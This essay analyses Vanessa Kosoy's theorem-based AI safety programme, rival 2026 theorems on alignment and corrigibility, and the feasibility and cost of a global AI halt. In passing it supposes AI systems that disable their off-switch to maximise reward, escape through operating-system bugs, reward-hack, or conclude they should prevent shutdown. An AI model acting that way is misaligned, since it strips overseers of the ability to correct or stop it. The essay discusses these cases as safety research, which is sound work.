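One of Kosoy's theorems shows how large the gap between a proof and a real system can be. Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning apply only to worlds that reset after each attempt or contain no traps. Kosoy proved one for worlds that have traps and never reset. At each step, her agent either acts or lets a person act. It acts only if it is fairly confident that the person might do the same thing, and it defers to the person less often as it learns.

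The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The person and the agent can take exactly the same actions, and they take turns.
- The person never falls into a trap, and at least sometimes takes the best action.
- The agent has a set of hypotheses about the world, revises its confidence in them by Bayes' rule, and has the truth somewhere in the set.

An agent that helps run a chemical plant might have two hypotheses about a valve. One is that opening the valve at high pressure is safe, and that the operator does so half the time. The other is that opening it at high pressure would destroy the plant, and that the operator never does. The agent starts equally confident in both. If pressure rises ten times and the operator never opens the valve, the agent's confidence in the "safe" hypothesis falls to about 0.1%, and it leaves the valve alone. If the operator opens the valve even once at high pressure,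 the agent can discard the "dangerous" hypothesis.

Suppose that opening the valve is safe only when a tank further down the line is empty, and neither hypothesis includes the tank. The operator checks that the tank is empty and opens the valve. The agent concludes that opening the valve is always safe, and later does so when the tank is full. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when one of the hypotheses is true.

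A trained neural network is even further from what the theorem describes. It consists of a huge number of numerical settings that training has adjusted to reduce its errors. It contains no list of hypotheses that a developer could read, so nobody can check whether it includes the true one. A network that had learned to copy the operator might also behave strangely at a pressure that never occurred in training, and the proof does not limit how often that would happen.

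Kosoy answers that her bounds describe what an algorithm should achieve and leave open how it does so. She says that Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, satisfies a bound of this kind. She admits that "we can't prove much" about the version that uses a deep network "because we understand deep learning so poorly".

In the comments she goes further and claims that every reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must do well over time relative to some natural set of starting beliefs. She thinks this includes deep reinforcement learning, but researchers do not yet know how to describe its starting beliefs or how fast it learns. As a lead, she cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn. If she is right, there is a theorem about neural networks that no one has found yet. Until someone does, a plant manager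 cannot use it to predict what a network will do with the valve.

Another gap is that the guarantees cover only what the system sends through its intended output. A capable system might exploit a bug in the operating system and act through some other channel. Kosoy has suggested running the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

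She begins with strong assumptions and then relaxes them. An earlier theorem required the person's most likely action to be the best one. The version in Byrnes's example requires only that the person sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. She then proposed a design that also allows for the person making dangerous mistakes. It is meant to ensure that the AI system never makes things worse, judged by the person's own beliefs, than if the person had worked alone.

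In this design the user regularly reports how likely the task is to succeed or fail, and when. The system learns what the user tends to do and which actions the user later regards as successful. In Byrnes's illustration, it samples five things the user might do in the next hour and chooses the one that should leave the user most optimistic. If the user has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in that hour, the chance that any of the five samples contains one is at most 5%. The system takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. But the calculation depends on the user's judgement. If the user thinks the risk is 1% and it is really 10%, the true limit is 50% rather than 5%.

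### Where Byrnes and Kosoy disagree

Byrnes thinks Kosoy's approach to safety looks suspiciously easy. Many researchers have tried and failed to design an advanced system that would reliably leave its off-switch alone. With Kosoy's approach, they might not need to mention the switch in the proof. They would choose an objective that gives a low score to any system that seizes the switch, and then prove that their system scores well. Byrnes suspects that the difficulty remains in proving that the system scores well.

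Here too Kosoy points to cryptography, where a security proof rules out all attacks within the model without listing them. She says such proofs are hard work and still rest on assumptions nobody has proved.

Byrnes's more specific objection is about how a system learns to understand the world. In the simplest Bayesian picture, the agent has a list of hypotheses and keeps adjusting the probability of each. This updating isn't directed at any goal. Byrnes doubts that it could ever produce new concepts as well as people do. He compares inventing concepts to learning a video game, in which a player has to try different moves and find out much later which ones worked. A system that learned to think this way would set itself subgoals and make plans. It might conclude that it could understand its subject better if nobody could switch it off.

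If Byrnes is right, the danger appears while the system is learning about the world, before anyone uses its knowledge to choose actions. Researchers would then have to deal directly with what the system is trying to do before they could prove a regret bound for it, but the bound was supposed to solve that problem.

Kosoy agrees that advanced systems will have to learn which thoughts are worth having. She says she is trying to describe this kind of learning in her work on "Turing reinforcement learning", in which an agent can run programs and learn from their results. She denies that her approach is limited to simple Bayesian algorithms. She also says her framework does represent the danger Byrnes describes, as "malign" hypotheses among the agent's starting beliefs. Such a hypothesis might predict accurately for years and then mislead the agent when it mattered most. In her review of Christiano,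 she wrote that agents based on infra-Bayesian physicalism arguably avoid one form of this problem.

Byrnes and Kosoy agree on much of what a successful theory would have to explain, and Byrnes wants theorems too. They disagree about whether researchers can prove safety through a general bound on performance. No one has yet proved such a bound for an agent that invents concepts as well as people do, so Byrnes's objection remains unanswered. He rated his confidence as low and urged Kosoy to continue.

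### Recent theorems about alignment

Other theorists have recently produced results without using Kosoy's framework. One researcher wrote two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026, the first about how demanding alignment is in general and the second about a target that might be less demanding.

The first paper models alignment as a conversation between *N* agents, who may be people or AI systems, about *M* objectives. They exchange messages until they approximately agree on every objective, to within a margin ε, with high probability. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and may start with different beliefs. Even under these generous conditions, the number of bits they have to exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to:

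*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

Ignoring a constant factor, the expression is about 27 for one person, one AI system, one objective and a margin of 0.01. With 1,000 objectives instead of one, it is about 27,000.

Reaching agreement takes much more work if the amount also depends on *D*, the number of different situations that could matter to the objectives. Under some further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum grows in proportion to *M* × *N*² × *D*. *D* can be very large, because thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish about a billion situations. For agents with limited computing power, which learn by sampling the world, the work can grow exponentially with *D* when they have to agree about rare events.

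The researcher concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. The formula without *D* does not justify such a strong conclusion, because aligning AI with 1,000 values takes only 1,000 times as much effort as aligning it with one. The task becomes hopeless if people need a separate value for nearly every situation, or if the AI has to be right in every rare case. The same reasoning leads to a more useful conclusion about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in ways its designers did not intend. Since developers with limited resources cannot check every situation, the researcher advises them to concentrate on those where errors would do the most harm.

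One commenter pointed out that language models already absorb an enormous amount of information about human values. Their training text might contain 10^15 bits, so developers might need to add only a little more information to point a model to the right values. The researcher replied that the theorem's minimum applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter accepted this, but answered that some bits are much easier to get than others. That seems right, and it makes the theorem less useful to developers, because the minimum doesn't reflect how hard the bits are to get.

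The second paper is about corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction. It uses a game in which a person may want to switch the system off, and each may see only part of the situation. The researcher proves that a system that maximises a single unrestricted reward cannot guarantee corrigibility. For example, if finishing a task earns 10 points and keeping the off-switch working earns 5, a system that adds up its points will disable the switch whenever it can't do both.

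The proposed system keeps five scores and ranks them strictly:

1. Defer to the person.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

No gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. The researcher proves that, with large enough gaps between the priorities, the system's best policy is corrigible no matter how irrational the person is or what the person and the system can each see. Another theorem shows that, in games with many steps, the system's chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors in its learned scores and its planning, not exponentially.

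Readers questioned whether the list was complete. One pointed out that it does not mention keeping people alive, though people must be alive to use an off-switch. The researcher answered that the fourth score already rules out killing everyone, because that would destroy so many options for later correction, and that designers could add an explicit rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes a system that already has these priorities. Another reader accepted the mathematics but said the challenge was to give an actual AI system those priorities. The researcher suggests using the reward from ordinary training as the fifth score, but leaves open how well this would work with current language models.

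The same paper proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether it will remain safe forever. Inspectors can check behaviour over a limited period with a reasonable amount of computation. The impossibility result is less of a problem for the conservative strategy, because researchers would design one system together with a proof of its safety and would not need a test that works on every system.

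The two papers support the idea that theorists can make precise statements about alignment, but they support a different target from Kosoy's. She thinks it is more promising for an AI system to learn and pursue its user's values than to accept correction, and she disagrees with both Christiano and Yudkowsky on this.

### Who can question the assumptions?

Each of these proofs is only as good as its assumptions, so other people have to be able to challenge those assumptions. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* warned in 2026 that very few people can yet do this for COSI, Kosoy's current proposal. The post is sceptical of the whole approach and argues that every attempt so far to state mathematically how an AI system should relate to its user has got something wrong.

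The best-known attempts are "assistance games", in which the system treats a person's behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. They seem to work if the person is perfectly rational, or if the designers can specify every way the person is not. COSI starts from different assumptions. The post allows that a clean mathematical definition may exist, but argues that it would be hard to be certain of having found it, because an unnoticed philosophical confusion could invalidate the reasoning.

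Many machine-learning researchers would reply that nobody can define a cat mathematically either, yet networks recognise cats very well. According to the post, a system could indeed learn what people want in the same way. But a cat detector's mistakes can be corrected later because it does not try to stop anyone from correcting them. The system would have to learn to care about what people want reliably and early, before it was competent enough to interfere with its own training.

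Kosoy's comparison with cryptography suggests that COSI needs more people trying to break it. Cryptographers also depend on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They trust these because many skilled people have spent decades trying to break them, and would have become famous if they had succeeded. Far fewer people have tried to break COSI. CORAL welcomes criticism but is too small to provide enough itself, and outsiders would need to learn a lot of unfamiliar mathematics before they could help, which a long halt would give them time to do.

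## Can other AI development be stopped for long enough?

Governments would have to maintain such a halt until the defense system was ready. Kosoy's main fear is that someone governments failed to stop will build unaligned transformative AI first, and it may be impossible to speed up the research much.

### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares illustrates the problem with an imaginary research programme of 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of those years into five-year pieces, so 180 people could complete them in five years. The other 100 are four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join, because every step builds on the one before. The researchers would finish in time if powerful AI were 26 years away, but not if someone brought it forward by two years, even if the faster progress in AI let them complete all of the other 900 person-years.

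Soares expects theory to involve more of this sequential work than experiments do. Thousands of people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time, but a new science often starts from slightly wrong concepts, and researchers build on them until a younger generation knows enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they are unlikely to fit into the last five years before powerful AI arrives. Some researchers plan to advance capabilities now and turn to safety near the end, when they will have better systems to study and more money. Soares objects that this would leave them very little time, even with many colleagues.

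He would like many more people to try research on agent foundations, but he guesses that it will not work, and he does not conclude that everyone should bet on theory.

But new concepts sometimes arrive quickly. A commenter on a strategy update by MIRI (2024) thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and gave Newton, Einstein and Darwin as examples of sudden progress. Darwin is an odd choice, since he worked on natural selection for about 20 years before he published *On the Origin of Species*. The commenter's better point was that only 10 to 20 people had tried to find an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared a background. If progress depends on someone having the right idea, recruiting people who think differently would raise the chance of success each year. Soares's example does not allow for this.

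### MIRI changes its plan

MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until the science had changed drastically. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described such a halt as hitting the brakes "for a very long time".

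MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and slightly more hopeful about politics. GPT-4 was more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and when most of its researchers were polled in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than anything else. By December MIRI (2024) was writing that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

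One staff member publicly disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, and that it would achieve more over the next few years by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation.

MIRI's change of plan supports step 1 of Kosoy's strategy more than step 2. After spending years on the theory, MIRI decided that the theory would not be ready in time unless governments stopped other AI development.

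### A model of the race

A simple model shows how much a halt could help. Suppose that the theory takes *T* years on average, and that without it somebody builds unaligned transformative AI after *U* years on average. Each has the same chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance that the theory comes first is:

*U* / (*T* + *U*)

With invented figures of 20 years for the theory and 5 years for unaligned AI, the chance that the theory comes first is 5/(20 + 5), or 20%. If a partial halt stretches the 5 years to 20, the chance rises to 50%. Stretching them to 50 years raises it to about 71%, and reaching 90% would take 180 years. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so researchers would raise the chance as much by halving the time they need for the theory as governments would by doubling the time until unaligned AI.

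The model favors the theorists because it assumes they have about a 5% chance of finishing in the first year. If Soares is right, they have almost no chance of finishing that soon. Suppose instead that the theory has four stages that researchers must complete one after another, and that each takes five years on average. If unaligned AI is also five years away on average, the theorists have an even chance of finishing each stage before it arrives, and a 1 in 16 chance of finishing all four. Their chance is even lower if the theory always takes exactly 20 years.

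| Average time until unaligned AI | Theory may arrive in any year (average 20) | Theory has four stages in sequence (average 20) | Theory takes exactly 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 years | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| 50 years | 71% | 68% | 67% |

A long halt would leave time for work that has to be done in sequence, but without a halt, a plan that depends on such work has little chance of succeeding. Soares's argument is therefore a strong reason to want a halt, and a reason to be pessimistic about any plan to finish the theory without one.

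The model leaves out the time researchers need to test the theory and build the defense system once the theory is finished. It also leaves out the possibility that they never find a theory, or that other developers align their AI without one. Finally, it assumes that a halt can only lengthen the wait for unaligned AI, which many critics of a halt dispute.

### How a halt could backfire

In the best-known version of their case, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that a pause would help less careful developers, let unused computing power build up, and deprive safety researchers of systems to study.

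She expects some countries to stay out of any agreement, or to sign it and cheat, because AI is so valuable to armies and economies. The researchers who care least about safety would work for companies in those countries, perhaps without leaving home. Others would set up illegal laboratories and rent computers abroad. Companies that stayed within the law would look for loopholes, such as building a model that has fewer parameters than the limit but uses them more efficiently.

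Belrose wrote that countries outside a pause would keep improving their AI, but somewhat more slowly. More recent estimates suggest that they could slow down considerably. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaks and theft. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

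ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead. That is a good answer to Belrose if the plan is to slow down. If the United States stopped completely, Chinese developers would soon run out of American advances to follow, but they would continue with their own research. A lead of about a year would not last through 20 years of theoretical work, so Kosoy's strategy needs China to stop as well.

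Belrose's argument about computing power is stronger against a long pause than a short one. She notes that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million after ten years and $4 million after twenty, even if nobody had found a better method. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much more capable systems, and people would have less time to notice and correct the systems' faults. Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the jump, though Belrose doubts that governments would manage it.

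Kosoy's halt would end only when the defense system was ready, so an unplanned release of all that computing power is a greater worry than a planned one. More and more groups could afford to break the halt as it went on. In the table's example where the theory takes exactly 20 years and unaligned AI takes 50 on average, the theorists finish first 67% of the time. If the yearly chance of unaligned AI starts at the same level but doubles every ten years as computers get cheaper, that falls to 42%. Governments could also restrict the development of new chips, but Belrose points out that this is politically much harder because so many other products use them.

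Her argument about safety research has held up less well. She wrote that a pause would confine researchers to models no more capable than GPT-4, which developers could "already align pretty well". A pause starting now would leave researchers with GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, which have well-documented faults and which nobody fully understands. Those models would give them plenty to study for years, though they could not test their methods on anything more capable.

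Belrose also makes a historical argument that bears directly on step 2. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general system to experiment on. They worked mainly on theory and toy examples, and she thinks they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She expects a pause to produce another such period, in which plausible mistakes become orthodoxy because no experiment exposes them. MIRI's account of its own progress partly supports her. But the field was tiny then and capability research continued throughout, so that period is weak evidence of what thousands of researchers could do in a real halt. Kosoy also plans experiments to catch such mistakes, although the experiments would come after much of the theory.

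### Could governments enforce one?

David Manheim, who later co-wrote *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, replied under Belrose's essay that she had attacked a straw man by arguing against a temporary pause in a few countries. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws immediately, as a first step towards an international agreement that would allow only systems that their developers could show were safe. Belrose answered that calling a policy a first step does not guarantee a second. Without a second step, countries would be left with the partial pause she feared.

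The two also disagreed about the risks of a successful global moratorium. Belrose put the chance that one would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%, because she thought only something like a world government could enforce it. Manheim pointed out that treaties had mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government.

In the same discussion, Gerald Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and immediately useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and human cloning. Neither is a close match, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and no country expected human cloning to give it a military advantage. Nuclear arms control is closer, but as Monroe said, the great powers agreed to it after they had built their own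 arsenals.

Belrose also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, replied that most new technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. That seems right, but it only shows that a halt is worth considering and doesn't make one easier to enforce.

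*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) makes the case that enforcement would fail quickly. Its author supported a pause, discussed it with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, and came away more doubtful. antra gave several reasons:

- A secret nuclear weapon is of little use, because it deters nobody until other countries know about it. A secret AI system is useful every day.
- Few people look for cheaper ways to build advanced AI, because they expect the leading companies to get there first. If the law held those companies back, the search would become worthwhile for many smaller groups.
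- Threatening to regulate computing power would create a black market, and untracked chips would scatter immediately.
- Politicians would find it almost impossible to end a pause once it had begun. People who foresaw this would have a reason to break it early.
- A pause designed to keep people in charge might teach AI systems to see them as opponents.

antra thought that a ban on training new systems could not hold for more than three or four years. The race model suggests how little that would achieve. Suppose everyone obeyed for four years, after which unaligned AI was again five years away on average. If the theory could arrive in any year, its chance of coming first would rise from 20% to about 35%. If it took exactly 20 years, the chance would rise from 2% to 4%.

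The three or four years are a guess, however, and antra offered no calculation to support them. Monroe, who also opposed a pause, gave a reason to think enforcement might be easier. Advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can find a big cluster by the electricity it uses. A halt could therefore be enforced reasonably well at first, but inspectors would lose this advantage as smaller clusters became powerful enough to develop such models.

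*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* still argues that a well-prepared slowdown could work if governments had the plan ready before the next serious incident. antra replied that professional politicians would take over the plan when it mattered, and that even with a 50% chance of good regulation, bad regulation in the other half of cases would permanently damage the prospects for alignment. This conclusion depends partly on antra's unusual values. antra agrees that AI is moving too fast, but counts some futures in which people lose power as good, provided that varied forms of sentient life survive. Someone who regards those futures as disasters has much more reason to accept the risk of bad regulation.

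### If the halt fails

Kosoy accepts that regulation might fail. She argues that her strategy would not fail badly in that case, because theorems are harder to exploit than the opaque systems that incrementalists study. She also hopes that people could foresee and avoid the dangers of AI built on solid theory.

That hope depends on the halt, because if it fails, other developers will keep finding capabilities by trial and error, and the theory will not help anyone foresee the dangers of systems that were not based on it. The rest of Kosoy's argument is stronger, but it shows only that the theorists would do little harm. In the table, they lose the race between 80% and 98% of the time without a halt.

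If the halt fails, the programme's unfinished work could still help other developers align systems of a different design. That would require results that apply to neural networks, but Kosoy gives the theory of deep learning low priority. Her caution about capabilities makes the programme less dangerous in that case, but also less helpful to those developers.

Soares notes another, less obvious danger of theory: unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to bring powerful AI closer, but may bring it much closer when it does. Individual mainstream discoveries matter less because somebody else would probably have made them within months. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away. A mainstream project with a 50% chance of bringing it a month closer would bring it half a month closer on average, while a theoretical project with a 5% chance of halving the remaining time would bring it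 three months closer. Soares still prefers the theoretical work, because he expects its researchers to be more careful about what they publish and most machine-learning researchers to ignore it.

Careless groups may also find theorems easier to exploit than they did when Kosoy wrote her post in 2023. AI agents now do a great deal of programming and can try dozens of training methods in a few days, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on alignment failures. This probably makes it easier to turn a theorem into a working system, so the theorists have more reason to keep directly applicable results to themselves.

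### Slowing down in 2026

In early 2026, the leading companies seemed to be moving away from any kind of pause. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to another, and a halt has to solve that problem.

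People had been using "pacing the frontier" as a name for a slowdown since July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took it up in an essay in September. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that he called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace their progress, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

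On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping would advance it at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also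 said they would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Amodei went further on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and the company was moving engineers from capabilities to safety.

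He also proposed federal legislation, arguing that only a law would bring widespread compliance. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally and before releasing it. The government or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

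This is much more than supporters of a slowdown could have expected in 2023, but far less than Kosoy's strategy needs. If every developer in the world had joined Anthropic's six-week delay, the theorists' chance in the simplest version of the race model would have risen from 20% to about 20.5%. Kosoy wants everyone outside one programme to stop until a theory is ready. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed that, and Amodei wants companies to build more powerful systems carefully rather than stop.

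Slowing down could still make a halt easier later. A government that licenses testers, places evaluators inside companies and can block a release already has part of what it would need to order a halt. MIRI argued similarly in 2024 that governments unwilling to impose a moratorium should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose one later. So far the United States has only a voluntary accord and proposals for a law. The incident channel with China would let the two governments warn each other about a dangerous project but, as Bessent described it, would not oblige either to shut the project down.

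### Could AI speed up the theory?

Theorists who cannot get a long halt could try to finish their work sooner, perhaps by using AI to do mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include claims about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, both long-studied subjects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so they cannot all be counted as new theorems yet.

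Even if many of the results hold up, they address a different kind of question from the hardest ones in Kosoy's programme. Mathematicians stated the Hodge conjecture precisely long ago, but Kosoy's researchers still have to find the right definitions of an agent, a user and a goal. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by a goal.

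If proofs take 12 of the 20 years of theory and finding the right concepts takes 8, AI that makes the proofs ten times faster would cut the total to 9.2 years. The theorists' chance of finishing before unaligned AI is built would rise from 20% to 35%. But AI also speeds up its own development, and if the same systems cut the time to unaligned AI from 5 years to 2.3, the chance would fall back to 20%.

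AI might also help develop the concepts. Soares's 25 years of sequential work are 25 years of human thought, and a system that reasoned much faster could complete the same steps sooner. But researchers would have to judge whether its concepts were right, and a system capable of inventing a new science of agents might already be the kind of system that the science was supposed to make safe.

A halt would change this calculation, because researchers could use existing models to work on the theory while nobody built more capable ones. The halt Kosoy describes would not forbid this, although the theorists would need access to systems like OpenAI's unreleased model. Using models for this work gives governments some reason to delay the halt, since each new generation would be a better mathematical assistant. But Soares's warning to researchers who plan to leave safety until the end applies here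 too, because each year spent waiting for a better assistant leaves one less year for work that the assistant cannot speed up.

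## Is the delay worth its cost?

Kosoy expects a competent civilization to choose the conservative strategy because it avoids unnecessary risk. But a risk is unnecessary only if people can avoid it without giving up too much. If advanced AI could cure cancer, a 20-year halt would mean another 20 years of people dying of it. The argument is incomplete until someone compares those deaths with the ones a halt might prevent.

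### What a competent civilization would do

An ideal civilization could halt AI development everywhere and resume it once the theory was ready. Real governments would have to judge the halt they could get, which some developers might evade and which might never end. Individuals face a different choice because they control neither the halt nor the research. A mathematician who expects no halt might still work on the theory because few other people can. An engineer who would welcome a halt might do more good by improving the monitoring at a company that refuses to stop. Kosoy concedes that her argument does not settle these cases.

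A commenter on Kosoy's post doubted even her claim about an ideal civilization. The commenter thought she was assuming that a competent civilization would care about the distant future and have roughly utilitarian values, though most people do not. The commenter had no objection if "competent" simply means having those values, but then her argument gives people with other values little reason to agree.

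People don't need to care about the distant future to want to stay alive. Shulman and Thornley make this case for catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermists give great weight to future generations, and Shulman and Thornley argue that one of the best-known longtermist arguments implies that governments should reduce the risk of human extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument, but that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

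In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

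That is a good answer to the commenter about spending. A halt is harder to justify this way, because it may lead to deaths as well as cost money.

### How long people alive now should wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose that building transformative AI today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting would cut the risk to 5%. Suppose also that the benefits would be so large that living people care only about their chance of receiving them. If developers go ahead now, that chance is 80%. If they wait *t* years, an average person has to survive both the wait and the launch, so the chance is:

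0.95 × e^(−0.008*t*)

The two are equal when:

*t* = ln(0.95/0.80) / 0.008 ≈ 21 years

A shorter wait improves the average living person's chances and a longer one reduces them. The true break-even wait is slightly shorter, because the yearly death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

The wait is worthwhile for anyone who has at least an 84% chance of surviving it (0.80/0.95). A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country could therefore wait about 40 years. Someone with a 5% annual chance of dying, typical at around 80, could wait little more than three.

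If waiting reduces the risk by less, the break-even point comes much sooner. The last column of the table uses the 2.5% annual death rate that Bostrom assumes in his model.

| Risk after waiting, if it is 20% now | Break-even wait if 0.8% die each year | Break-even wait if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 15 years | 5 years |
| 15% | 8 years | 2 years |
| 19% | 1½ years | 6 months |

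The theory might also fail. If researchers have only an even chance of cutting the risk to 5%, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the average risk after the halt is 12.5% and the break-even length falls to 11 years. A 20-year halt, which would roughly break even if the theory were certain to work, would then be too long.

People who think AI is more dangerous should be willing to wait longer. If the risk is 50% now and waiting would cut it to 5%, waiting is worthwhile as long as more than 53% of the people now alive would still be alive at the end of the wait. It would take several decades for the share to fall that low.

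### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

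(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has very little bearing on the conservative strategy, because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and Kosoy wants to launch later. One reader also pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find abhorrent.

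Bostrom's second model is more relevant, because it lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and yearly reduction. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year and 2.6 years if it falls by 50% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the waits are 9.4 and 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately at either starting risk, because waiting gains them too little. Waits of several decades make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

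These waits are short partly because Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies every year. That rate gives the right life expectancy, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most of those deaths will come decades later, when people who are now young have grown old.

The difference matters a great deal. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

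(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Take a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that *k* is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, people should launch when the risk reaches 19%, after eight months. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, they should wait until it reaches 6%, which takes almost 11 years. Allowing for the ageing of people now alive would shorten the wait a little. Bostrom's own reasoning supports a much longer delay than those in his table, but not an open-ended one.

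Changing other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. A breakthrough in ordinary medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom models such a breakthrough, but a reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is, even though a long halt would give medicine more time to improve.

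Bostrom also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, a view that would justify much longer delays. Against it, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

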